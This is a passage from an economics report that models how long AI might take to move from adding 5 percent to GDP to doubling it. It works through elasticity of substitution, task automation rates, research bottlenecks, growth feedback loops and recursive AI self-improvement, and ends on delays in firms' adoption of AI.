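σ hardly matters for small improvements. Producing 1 percent more of A raises output by about half a percent in every row, because A accounts for half of all spending. This is a case of Hulten's theorem. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to estimate modest gains from AI without knowing σ. But the effect of very large improvements depends almost entirely on σ. Two economists who disagree about σ could therefore agree on when AI will add its first few percent to GDP and still disagree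 completely about the doubling.

### What unlimited software or office work would add

Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to a whole economy. Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive, and that these tasks are worth a share s of GDP today. The other tasks stay as they are. The sum inside the formula has one part for each group, and with competitive prices each part's share of the sum equals the group's share of GDP. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so the first group's part shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. A fraction 1 − s of the sum is left:

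(new GDP / old GDP)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

Solving for the ratio gives

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP, since labour earns about two thirds and they count half of that as cognitive.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
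| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times GDP |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19.)

Assuming infinite productivity makes little difference at low values of σ. If AI made cognitive work only ten times as productive, GDP would still rise by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 43 percent at σ = 0.5. The assumption matters a great deal at σ = 0.75, where a tenfold improvement multiplies GDP by 1.8 and infinite productivity multiplies it by 3.4.

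By this formula, automating cognitive work alone might never double GDP. If the automated work accounts for a third of GDP, a doubling requires σ to be above about 0.63. If σ is lower, the economy can't reach Barak's end point until machines also take over physical work, however good the software gets. Epoch AI's estimate that automating all remote work would at least double the economy must therefore rely on easier substitution, a larger share of the economy or gains that this formula leaves out.

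Doubling GDP requires unlimited productivity in tasks worth 80 percent of GDP at σ = 0.3, 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 21 percent at σ = 0.75. A 5 percent gain in GDP requires unlimited productivity in tasks worth 11, 5 and 2 percent of GDP, respectively.

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task from people. At σ = 0.3, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth continued because machines spread to new tasks. Improving machines only at their old tasks would have contributed less and less, as improvements in computers do now.

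### An interval from the automation rate

If growth depends on machines taking over new tasks, the interval should depend on how fast they do so. The calculation that follows is this report's own and is deliberately simple. People do a share h of all tasks, and this share shrinks at a constant rate x. Machines have unlimited output in every task they do, and the output of each remaining human task stays the same. GDP is then proportional to h^(−σ/(1−σ)), so it grows at the rate σx/(1−σ). To go from 5 percent above its no-AI level to 100 percent above, GDP has to grow by a factor of 2/1.05, which takes

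interval = ((1−σ)/σ) × ln(2/1.05) / x

The table uses the rates from the previous section's discussion of automation. They compound continuously, so at 139 percent a year the human share falls to a quarter of its previous size each year.

| Automation rate (x) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139% a year (Barak's main case) | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 9.5% a year (his milder case) | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 years |
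| 4% a year (computer manufacturing) | 38 years | 16 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.7% a year (American business since 1950) | 88 years | 38 years | 13 years |

The longest interval is more than 500 times the shortest. Most of that difference comes from x, which varies by a factor of about 80 between the top and bottom rows. Lowering σ from 0.75 to 0.3 makes any interval seven times as long, so people who agree on x can still disagree a lot. In Barak's milder case, for example, AI adds about 4 percent a year to growth at σ = 0.3 and nearly 10 percent at σ = 0.5.

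GDP can still double if people always keep a few tasks. At σ = 0.3, it has doubled when people still do a fifth of the tasks they started with. If 5 percent of those tasks can never go to machines and the rest follow Barak's main case, the interval rises only from 1.1 to about 1.3 years. The remaining tasks limit output after the doubling. At σ = 0.3, even unlimited productivity in the other 95 percent of tasks would only multiply GDP by 3.6, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent.

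The table leaves out several things, most of which would lengthen the intervals. It treats all automation as due to AI, but machines would probably have kept taking over tasks at about 1.7 percent a year without it. The bottom row would then measure only ordinary progress. In the row above it, only 2.3 of the 4 percentage points would be due to AI, and the interval at σ = 0.5 would be 28 years instead of 16.

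It also assumes that machines have unlimited output in their old tasks as well as their new ones. But AI may not raise the output of a cement kiln or a delivery van. Suppose that existing machines earn 40 percent of all income, that their output stays fixed, and that AI affects only the tasks people do now. Every interval at σ = 0.5 then becomes about 2.7 times as long. At σ = 0.3, GDP never doubles, because it stalls at 48 percent above its starting level even after AI has taken over every human task. Investment would relieve this shortage by adding kilns and vans, but that takes years, and the delay matters most in the top row.

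Finally, x stays constant and firms use every new ability immediately. Research doesn't speed up, although it has weak links of its own.

### Where the freed workers go

One omission works in the other direction. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it can do something else, and the calculation above leaves them idle. Suppose instead that the whole workforce spreads evenly over the tasks that remain. Each task then has 1/h times as many workers, and GDP is proportional to h^(−1/(1−σ)), the same exponent that Jones and Tonetti derive for labour concentrating on fewer tasks. The interval becomes

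interval = (1−σ) × ln(2/1.05) / x

which is the earlier interval multiplied by σ. In Barak's milder case, it falls from 16 years to 4.7 at σ = 0.3, from 7 to 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and from 2.3 to 1.7 at σ = 0.75. Moving workers helps most when σ is low, because that is when the remaining tasks are the tightest limit. It also makes the value of σ much less important, since the intervals at 0.3 and 0.75 now differ by a factor of 2.8 instead of 7.

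This clears up a reader's question to Barak. On Windows on Theory, Barak estimates that cognitive labour is at least 30 percent of GDP, so fully automating it could multiply GDP by at most 1/0.7, an increase of about 43 percent. The reader thought this gain came from freed workers moving to other jobs, and asked whether diminishing returns should make it smaller, as they do for Barak's virtual workers, which have an exponent of 0.6.

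The 1/0.7 figure is Jones and Tonetti's formula at σ = 0.5, and it leaves out any gain from freed workers taking other jobs. If cognitive workers earn 30 percent of income, other workers 30 percent and machines 40 percent, then unlimited cognitive output with nobody changing jobs raises GDP to 1 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43 times its old level. If the cognitive workers all move to the other jobs, they double the labour there, and GDP rises to 1 / (0.4 + 0.15) = 1.82 times its old level. The reader was right about diminishing returns, since doubling the labour in those jobs raises output by only 27 percent. But those returns reduce an extra gain that Barak hadn't counted, so his "at most" is too strong.

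Whether cognitive automation alone can reach Barak's end point depends on retraining as well as on σ. With Jones and Tonetti's shares of a third each for cognitive work, other work and machines, GDP exactly doubles at σ = 0.5 if cognitive output is unlimited and all cognitive workers move to other work. Under the same conditions, GDP rises by 48 percent at σ = 0.3.

People don't change occupation quickly, though. Korinek and colleagues model displaced cognitive workers who have to search for jobs elsewhere, such as a software engineer who may struggle to become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Hardly anyone would have time to retrain in a year or less, so the original table is the better guide for its top row. Over fifteen years or more, most people could change occupation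 or a new generation could choose different ones, so multiplying by σ makes more sense.

### Evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ directly for all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They cite Gechert and colleagues, who surveyed many such studies and found an average of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval.

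Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour should be higher than σ. When wages rise, a firm can buy more of the tasks that machines already do, and it can also hand new tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first.

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 instead. They take it from earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on an estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. They also note that some estimates based on occupations are above 1. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, so he has used both 0.3 and 0.5 in one year. He may have used a third value. Bayesian Investor, who heard him speak, gives his σ as 0.2 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Conversable Economist reports from Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that automating cognitive work worth half of the economy's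 inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at σ = 0.2. With workers fixed in place, every interval is four times as long at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.5.

Past productivity growth gives a rough check on σ. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and workers concentrate on the rest, labour productivity should rise by 1.7/(1−σ) percent a year from this alone. Jones and Tonetti put the actual rise since 1950 at 2.3 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, automation would account for about 2.4 points, roughly the whole rise. At σ = 0.5 it would account for 3.4 points, so something else must have been reducing productivity, by at least 0.9 percent a year in their calculations. At σ = 0.75 it would account for 6.8 points, which is hard to believe. The 13-year figure in the corner of the table therefore combines values of σ and x that don't fit the same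 history.

But the check is only as reliable as the automation rate, which came from ChatGPT. If the true rate is half as high, a σ of 0.5 easily fits, and even 0.6 is possible.

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent. They see this decline as what an elasticity below 1 predicts.

Computing's share of spending fell, as a σ below 1 predicts, but by much less than a σ of 0.3 implies. When a task's relative price falls by a factor of p, its share of spending should fall by a factor of p^(1−σ). Suppose that computing has become ten times cheaper since 2000, which surely understates the change. At σ = 0.3, its share should have fallen fivefold, to less than 1 percent. The actual fall, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, implies a σ of about 0.84, and a larger price fall would imply a value still closer to 1.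 Computers probably also took over new tasks in those years, which kept their share up. In that case the share reflects both σ and the spread of automation, and we can't use it to determine whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8.

Software development is the first place to look for weak links created by AI itself. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and support it, and AI may have sped up those steps much less.

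One can put these two figures into the two-task formula, with coding as task A and everything else as task B. Having 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases implies a σ of 0.3 if coding makes up half the cost of a release, 0.5 if it makes up 36 percent, and 1, which means no essential bottleneck, if it makes up a quarter. Part of the gap between activity and releases would appear at any σ because coding isn't the whole job, so the gap is weaker evidence for weak links than it looks. Some of the extra activity may also be worthless, and teams have had little time to reorganise around faster coding.

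Jones offers radiologists as another example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains this by the other tasks in the job, which become more valuable when reading scans gets cheap. Slow adoption and rising demand for scans could have produced the same outcome, so the example illustrates a low σ more than it measures one.

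### Why σ could be higher in the long run

All this evidence comes from periods when people had little time to adjust, or from an economy where machines did a fairly stable set of things. Over a decade or two, firms can redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce. A shop that can't automate its cashiers can have customers scan their own goods. A bank can close branches and put its services on a phone. The cashier and the bank clerk had seemed essential only because of how the business was organised. Changes like these can raise σ, and even a small rise, from 0.3 to 0.5, cuts the interval by more than half if workers stay put.

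The result also depends on what counts as substitution. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer are imperfect substitutes, with the same elasticity of substitution (σ = 0.5) as any two unrelated tasks. Many clients would surely care less about who did the review than this implies, provided it was good. The elasticity between AI and people doing the same work could be far above 1, even if the elasticity between reviewing contracts and laying bricks stays low.

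Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, because when every task is essential, inventing a new one can make the economy poorer by adding another weak link. Real inventions usually give people another option instead. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks with them, found it much more complicated with many of the same predictions, and left it for later research. If AI produces a stream of new goods that need little human work, people could shift their spending towards those and away from goods that depend on scarce labour. But people with plenty of cheap goods might instead spend their extra income on live music, personal care and other things they value partly because a person provides them.

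Coey criticises the model for assuming that new ideas make machines better at all tasks together. A task that holds back a large part of the economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so researchers and investors would aim for it. He also suggests that people may do the bottleneck tasks with AI rather than be replaced by it. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant can see more patients even if no machine can do her job. Aiming research at bottlenecks raises the automation rate, and better tools raise the output of the remaining human tasks, which the table holds fixed. Neither argument is about σ, but the effect on the interval is similar to that of a higher σ, because a low σ limits output less when the scarce tasks don't stay scarce for long.

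Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Jones and Tonetti accept the part of his logic that is right, since growth in their model also becomes explosive if machines can do every task. But his conclusion depends almost entirely on the robots, and software benchmarks such as METR's provide little evidence about when they will arrive.

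The elasticity σ would still matter after people stop being the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor expects other bottlenecks after 2030, such as energy, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change. If σ is low, any of these can limit output just as much as a shortage of doctors. The scarce input could grow at a different rate, though. A country can build power stations much faster than it can raise and train people, but it can't make more land.

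## Faster research and growth that feeds on itself

AI can raise output without taking over the scarce tasks that limit it, by speeding up research that makes those tasks more productive or less necessary. For example, a longer-lasting hip implant spares surgeons repeat operations, even if no machine can operate. A richer economy can then pay for more research, so growth could keep accelerating. Both effects would shorten the time to a doubled economy, but research also has bottlenecks, and discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances.

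### Research as a set of tasks

Barak's third model on Windows on Theory is a simplified version of the model of research on a fixed budget in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). (Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones who worked with Tonetti on the history of automation.) Benjamin Jones divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. People can do all of these tasks and machines can do some, where "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

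How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. The last is again an elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. Benjamin Jones's main example combines the tasks by their harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so he gives machines the other third.

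Suppose machines became infinitely good at the research tasks they already do. Progress would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 1/3)² = 2.25

The square comes from two gains of 50 percent. Unlimited output in tasks worth a third of spending raises total output by 50 percent, as it would in the whole economy at σ = 0.5. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 50 percent more people. A single laboratory could do that, but the world doesn't have 50 percent more researchers to hire. Benjamin Jones holds wages fixed because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. For all research at once, the limit would be nearer 1.5 until more people had trained as scientists.

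Even 1.5 may be too high, because much of the non-wage budget goes on buildings, materials and instruments that better software won't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the budget is again fixed, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

Machines can speed up research much more if they take over tasks from people. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do. With infinitely productive machines, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25/ρ². That factor is 4 if machines take over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 if they take over 90 percent.

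Benjamin Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. A tenfold speed-up requires ρ below 0.47, so however good the machines are, they must take over at least 53 percent of the human tasks, which Jones rounds to about half. The threshold changes with σ.

| σ between research tasks | Limit with infinitely good machines at today's machine tasks | Human tasks to automate before a tenfold speed-up is possible |
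|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.8 times | 68% |
| 1/2 | 2.25 times | 53% |
| 2/3 | 3.4 times | 30% |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Under these results, with σ = 0.5, even that wouldn't make research ten times as fast if more than half of the human tasks had to happen outside a computer. Pure mathematics and software design might speed up enormously, but drug development or particle physics only modestly.

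### Evidence on research bottlenecks

The best direct evidence comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated how output varied with the people working on it in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Every field appeared to have bottlenecks, and in the median field the relationship was close to a harmonic mean. But the study measured how well strong researchers make up for weak ones, and machines may not combine with people in the same way.

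Benjamin Jones also suggests checking whether a whole field speeds up when machines get vastly better at one important research task. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a single large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. More recently, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made protein structures much easier to predict, but drug design as a whole has not sped up to match.

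This test can make bottlenecks look stronger than they are. If problems in economics also got harder over the same decades, computers may have helped a great deal even though progress only held steady. Slow progress after a better tool arrives is evidence of bottlenecks, harder problems or both.

Benjamin Jones describes a further difficulty that the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) raised in a comment on the paper. Computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. One reason is that new tools can create new tasks for people. A detector that records far more collisions, for instance, leaves physicists with more data to interpret. If AI also creates new tasks for people, ρ will fall more slowly than it would if the list of tasks were fixed.

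Researchers could measure the shares directly. PaperBench, a test in which AI models try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best model in Benjamin Jones's account managed 21 percent of them. That figure dates from 2025, and reproducing a paper is easier than deciding which paper to write.

Large numbers of AI researchers also can't always make up for limited ability. Tadepalli criticises the usual models of AI research for treating research as a quantity of labour. Taken literally, they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, Tadepalli separates the share of tasks AI can do from its efficiency at them, much as Benjamin Jones does.

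### How long a tenfold speed-up takes

Barak begins with a simpler formula. If people still do a fraction ρ of research tasks and machines are λ times as productive as people at the rest, productivity rises by a factor of 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ). This factor can never exceed 1/ρ, so a tenfold rise requires machines to take over at least 90 percent of the tasks.

Benjamin Jones's full model is less demanding because laboratories can move money to whatever is holding them back. It also starts with machines already doing half of all research tasks. ρ then refers only to the tasks in the human half, and λ is the machine productivity multiple, or how many times more productive machines have become since the start. Barak derives this condition for a tenfold speed-up:

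9 / [(2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ]² ≥ 10

He adds the caveat "If I am following the math correctly", and his math is correct. The left side equals 1 at the start, when ρ and λ are both 1.

In his aggressive case, ρ shrinks by a factor of 4 each year and λ grows tenfold. After one year the speed-up is 8.1, and it reaches 10 about a month later. In his milder case, ρ shrinks by a factor of 1.1 a year. The table gives the years to a tenfold speed-up for these and two other rates. The slowest is the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business.

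| Yearly factor by which ρ shrinks | λ grows tenfold a year | λ doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.1 | 7.8 years | 8.7 years |
| 1.017 | 44 years | 44 years |

In the milder case, slowing the growth of λ from tenfold to twofold adds less than a year, because by the time machines have taken over half of the human tasks, they are already so productive that further improvement hardly matters. Barak concludes that the speed of automation matters much more than falling costs. This is true in the lower two rows, but in the top row machines take over tasks so quickly that their productivity becomes the constraint, and slower growth in λ doubles the wait. Every case also needs some growth in λ, because if it stayed at 1, even full automation would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25.

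Barak gets his tenfold growth in λ from the falling price of AI, but λ in this formula covers all research machines, including telescopes and animal laboratories, which don't get ten times cheaper every year. Suppose that machines never improve at half of the tasks they do today, and that AI becomes very productive at everything else it does. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 78 percent of the human tasks instead of 53 percent. In the milder case, that takes nearly 16 years, about twice as long as before.

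These results cover the time between machines doing half of research tasks and research getting faster. Barak's interval starts when AI adds 5 percent to GDP and ends with a larger economy, so these results are not estimates of it.

### Why ten times the research is not twice the GDP

Faster research makes productivity grow faster, so its effect on GDP builds up over time. Suppose productivity grows 1.8 percent a year without AI, and AI makes research in every field ten times as fast. If discoveries reach the economy immediately and don't get harder to find, productivity grows about 18 percent a year. GDP then goes from 5 percent above its no-AI level to double that level in about four years.

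The interval is much longer with smaller speed-ups. It is about 30 years if progress is 2.25 times as fast as before, and about 82 years if it is 1.44 times as fast. But even a 1.44-fold speed-up has large effects over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising productivity growth by that factor, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years. He suggests the term "economically meaningful AI" for gains like this.

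All of these intervals would be longer if ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this effect with a number usually written φ. If φ is 1, a given research effort keeps productivity growing at a constant rate, but if φ is below 1, each further percent of productivity growth takes more research than the last. Benjamin Jones cites evidence from Bloom and colleagues that φ is below 1 for the whole economy and for computer chips.

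The table repeats the tenfold speed-up case for several values of φ. It assumes the number of human researchers keeps growing just fast enough to maintain 1.8 percent growth without AI.

| φ | Years from a 5% to a 100% level gain | Largest possible level gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | unlimited |
| 0 | 6 | 900% |
| −1 | 11 | 216% |
| −2 | 28 | 115% |

When φ is below 1, a single speed-up in research raises growth only temporarily. As the economy moves ahead of its old path, research problems get harder and growth falls back to 1.8 percent. Growth stays high only if research effort keeps rising. With φ at −2, ten times the research effort barely doubles GDP.

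Speeding up only some fields causes a second problem, which Benjamin Jones calls the "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and the fields that advance slowly hold back the economy. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast in fields that serve half of the economy and stays at the same speed in the others. If σ between the two halves is 0.5 and workers stay where they are, GDP approaches twice its no-AI level but never reaches it. If workers move freely into the slower half, the interval is about ten years instead of four, even if ideas don't get harder to find.

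Research on software may be easier to automate than research on building methods or the care of the elderly, because a computer can run and score a software experiment in minutes. The economy gets the full benefit of a tenfold increase in research only if the increase reaches these other fields too.

### Growth that raises its own rate

Up to now, the speed-up in research has come from outside the economy. But growth can also raise its own rate, if more output pays for more research and the research raises output again. Let g be the growth rate and ε the feedback strength, the percentage by which growth rises when output rises by 1 percent. If output grows at rate g, growth itself rises by εg percent for each percent of g, or

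dg/dt = εg²

Solving this gives the time growth takes to go from g₁ to g₂:

years = (1/ε) × (1/g₁ − 1/g₂)

Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic, because it would become infinite at a definite date. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has used hyperbolic growth to reason about how long an AI takeoff would last. No economy can grow infinitely fast, so the equation can describe only the period before some limit slows growth.

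A one-year doubling requires g to be about 0.69 when growth compounds continuously. With ε = 1, going from 5 percent growth to 69 percent takes 1/0.05 − 1/0.69, or about 19 years. Growth accelerates slowly at first and then very quickly. It takes ten years to go from 5 to 10 percent, five to go from 10 to 20 percent, and less than four to go from 20 to 69 percent.

The last column of the table uses Barak's two points instead. It assumes that the economy starts at 2 percent growth and would have stayed there without AI.

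| Feedback strength (ε) | From 5% growth to a one-year doubling | From a 5% to a 100% level gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 years | 41 years |
| 1 | 19 years | 24 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 13 years |

These intervals are long because an economy growing at 2 percent takes years to produce the extra output that pays for the extra research. With ε = 1, growth is still below 9 percent a year when GDP reaches twice its no-AI level, well before growth becomes explosive. On the simple path where AI's gain quadruples every year, growth becomes explosive before GDP reaches that level.

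History gives some idea of ε. In this model, each doubling of output takes 1/2^ε as long as the one before (half as long if ε = 1), so Davidson's ratios of successive doubling times convert directly to values of ε. The ratios from before 1913 imply an ε between 1 and 1.6, and those since then imply an ε below 1. The steady growth of American income per person implies an ε close to zero.

One explanation for the change is that extra output once supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. Families in rich countries now have fewer children, so extra output no longer enlarges the population. AI could restore the link between output and ideas, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. This mechanism produces the increasing returns in Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth.

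In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not produce it without automated production, because a better factory that computers design in a day still has to be built.

### When feedback becomes explosive

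A single ε does not separate the sources of feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model a network of research fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The model also includes a loop through the economy, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

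Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose that a 1 percent advance in software raises the pace of new software discoveries by 0.7 percent. The growth rate is that pace divided by the level already reached, so growth slows if software advances alone. The same is true of hardware. Now suppose that a 1 percent advance in either field also raises the pace of discovery in the other by 0.4 percent. If both fields advance by 1 percent, the pace of discovery in each rises by 1.1 percent, more than the level does, so growth speeds up.

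For a larger network, the modeller puts these percentages in a table with one row and one column for each field. The table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, has to exceed 1. In the example it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A strong loop between a few fields can be enough, even if most fields contribute little.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, the model reached a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

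That is far stronger feedback than in the table above. Under the hyperbolic formula, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would need an ε of about 5.6 to reach infinite growth in six years. The level gain would then go from 5 to 100 percent in about two and a half years. The path in the simulation need not have this shape, since software may improve quickly before the rest of the economy speeds up. The six years also start only once AI can do all software research, which is a large assumption. The simulation by Jones and Tonetti also includes research feedback, but its growth accelerates far more slowly.

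*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar condition to successive generations of AI models, using the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is below 1, each generation's contribution to the next gets weaker. If it is above 1, the contributions grow, but the time needed to develop each new generation limits how fast. Rising difficulty can later push the ratio back below 1. Because improvements spread between AI companies, the ratio can also exceed 1 for the companies as a group when it doesn't for any single company. A company that measured only its own feedback could miss an acceleration across the industry.

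In all of these models, a machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. It could do all AI research and still produce smaller and smaller improvements if each took more work than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good had claimed in 1965 that such an "ultraintelligent machine" would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that chip-making has had a feedback loop for decades, since better chips run better design tools. Even with that loop, chip progress needed ever more researchers.

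### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop inside AI research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This would be a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

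- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 percent
- how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable AI models become when algorithms improve

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that the product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. From the productivity gains reported for AI engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents came into use, which puts the loop at roughly 0.6 of the required strength.

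A loop of that strength can still speed up progress a lot. If each improvement in algorithms makes AI good enough to produce another 0.6 times as large, the total (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) is 2.5 times the original improvement. If outside inputs kept growing at the same pace and the loop stayed at 0.6, algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's internal index fits a loop of this strength, but it could also fit the start of a much stronger one.

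Without the loop, the interval would be 4.3 years if AI's level gain doubled each year. If the loop made the logarithm of that gain grow 2.5 times as fast, the interval would fall to 1.7 years, even with no self-sustaining acceleration. This assumes that the whole speed-up in algorithms carries over to GDP, which is unlikely.

The estimate of 0.6 depends on uncertain inputs. At Epoch AI's pace of about 14 points a year, 9 percent per point compounds to more than a tripling of research productivity every year, which is a lot to infer from reported gains among engineers. The return to research is also uncertain. It equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth across the whole training process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Using the higher figure instead of the lower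 one nearly doubles the return, which would be enough to raise the estimate from 0.6 to above 1. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and say the feedback has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This result doesn't contradict the six-year simulation, because Davidson and colleagues assume that AI already does all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI contributes today. Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers.

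Past progress also depended on inputs that grew very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew even faster. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI researchers have many more ideas but no more chips to test them on, a lack of computing power could limit progress. This is hard to check because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI models as researchers.

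An acceleration might also be brief. AI is probably better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts it can't improve then take up a growing share of the computing power. If training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, eliminating one stage's use entirely only doubles efficiency. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as AI works through the parts it is good at.

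Their last distinction, between narrow and broad abilities, is the most important for GDP. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, such as writing and testing code, while the economy needs broader ones, including judgment in work that a computer can't easily score. AI could therefore become rapidly better at improving AI while its value to a hospital or a building firm rose much more slowly. Some of the narrow gains would reach the wider economy through software and mathematics, and others might spread later. AI companies could also benefit from an economic loop long before it appeared in national statistics, because their revenue already pays for more chips.

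## The delay between what AI can do and what firms use

A better AI model adds to GDP only after firms use it. Barak leaves this step out of his task model and writes on Windows on Theory that the model "ignores diffusion". Firms wait until AI costs less than the person doing the job, and then they have to change how they work. These delays lengthen the time between the first 5 percent and the doubling only if they are longer at the doubling.

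### When a machine undercuts a worker

A simple model of the cost comparison comes from Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know how far poor countries would fall behind if rich ones automated first, but his account of automation applies to any economy. A machine's cost of doing a task is

machine cost = ω × κ × e^(−λt)

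Here κ is how hard the task is to automate, and λ is the yearly rate at which quality-adjusted machine costs fall. The factor ω covers local conditions that make machines expensive or ineffective, such as high interest rates, unreliable power or a shortage of engineers. A firm automates the task once doing so costs less than paying a worker for the same output.

Suppose a worker does a task for $50 and a machine would do it for $5,000. The firm automates after two years if the machine's cost falls tenfold a year, but after more than six and a half years if the cost halves each year.

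Falling costs reach the easy tasks first and the hard ones later. If κ₁ is the difficulty of the last task automated at the 5 percent point and κ₂ the difficulty of the last one at the doubling, then

interval = ln(κ₂/κ₁) / λ

So the interval is the spread of difficulty between the two points, divided by how fast costs fall. The factor ω and the worker's cost cancel out, as Barak's messiness tax did. A country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers follows the same path, about ten years later if machine costs halve every three years.

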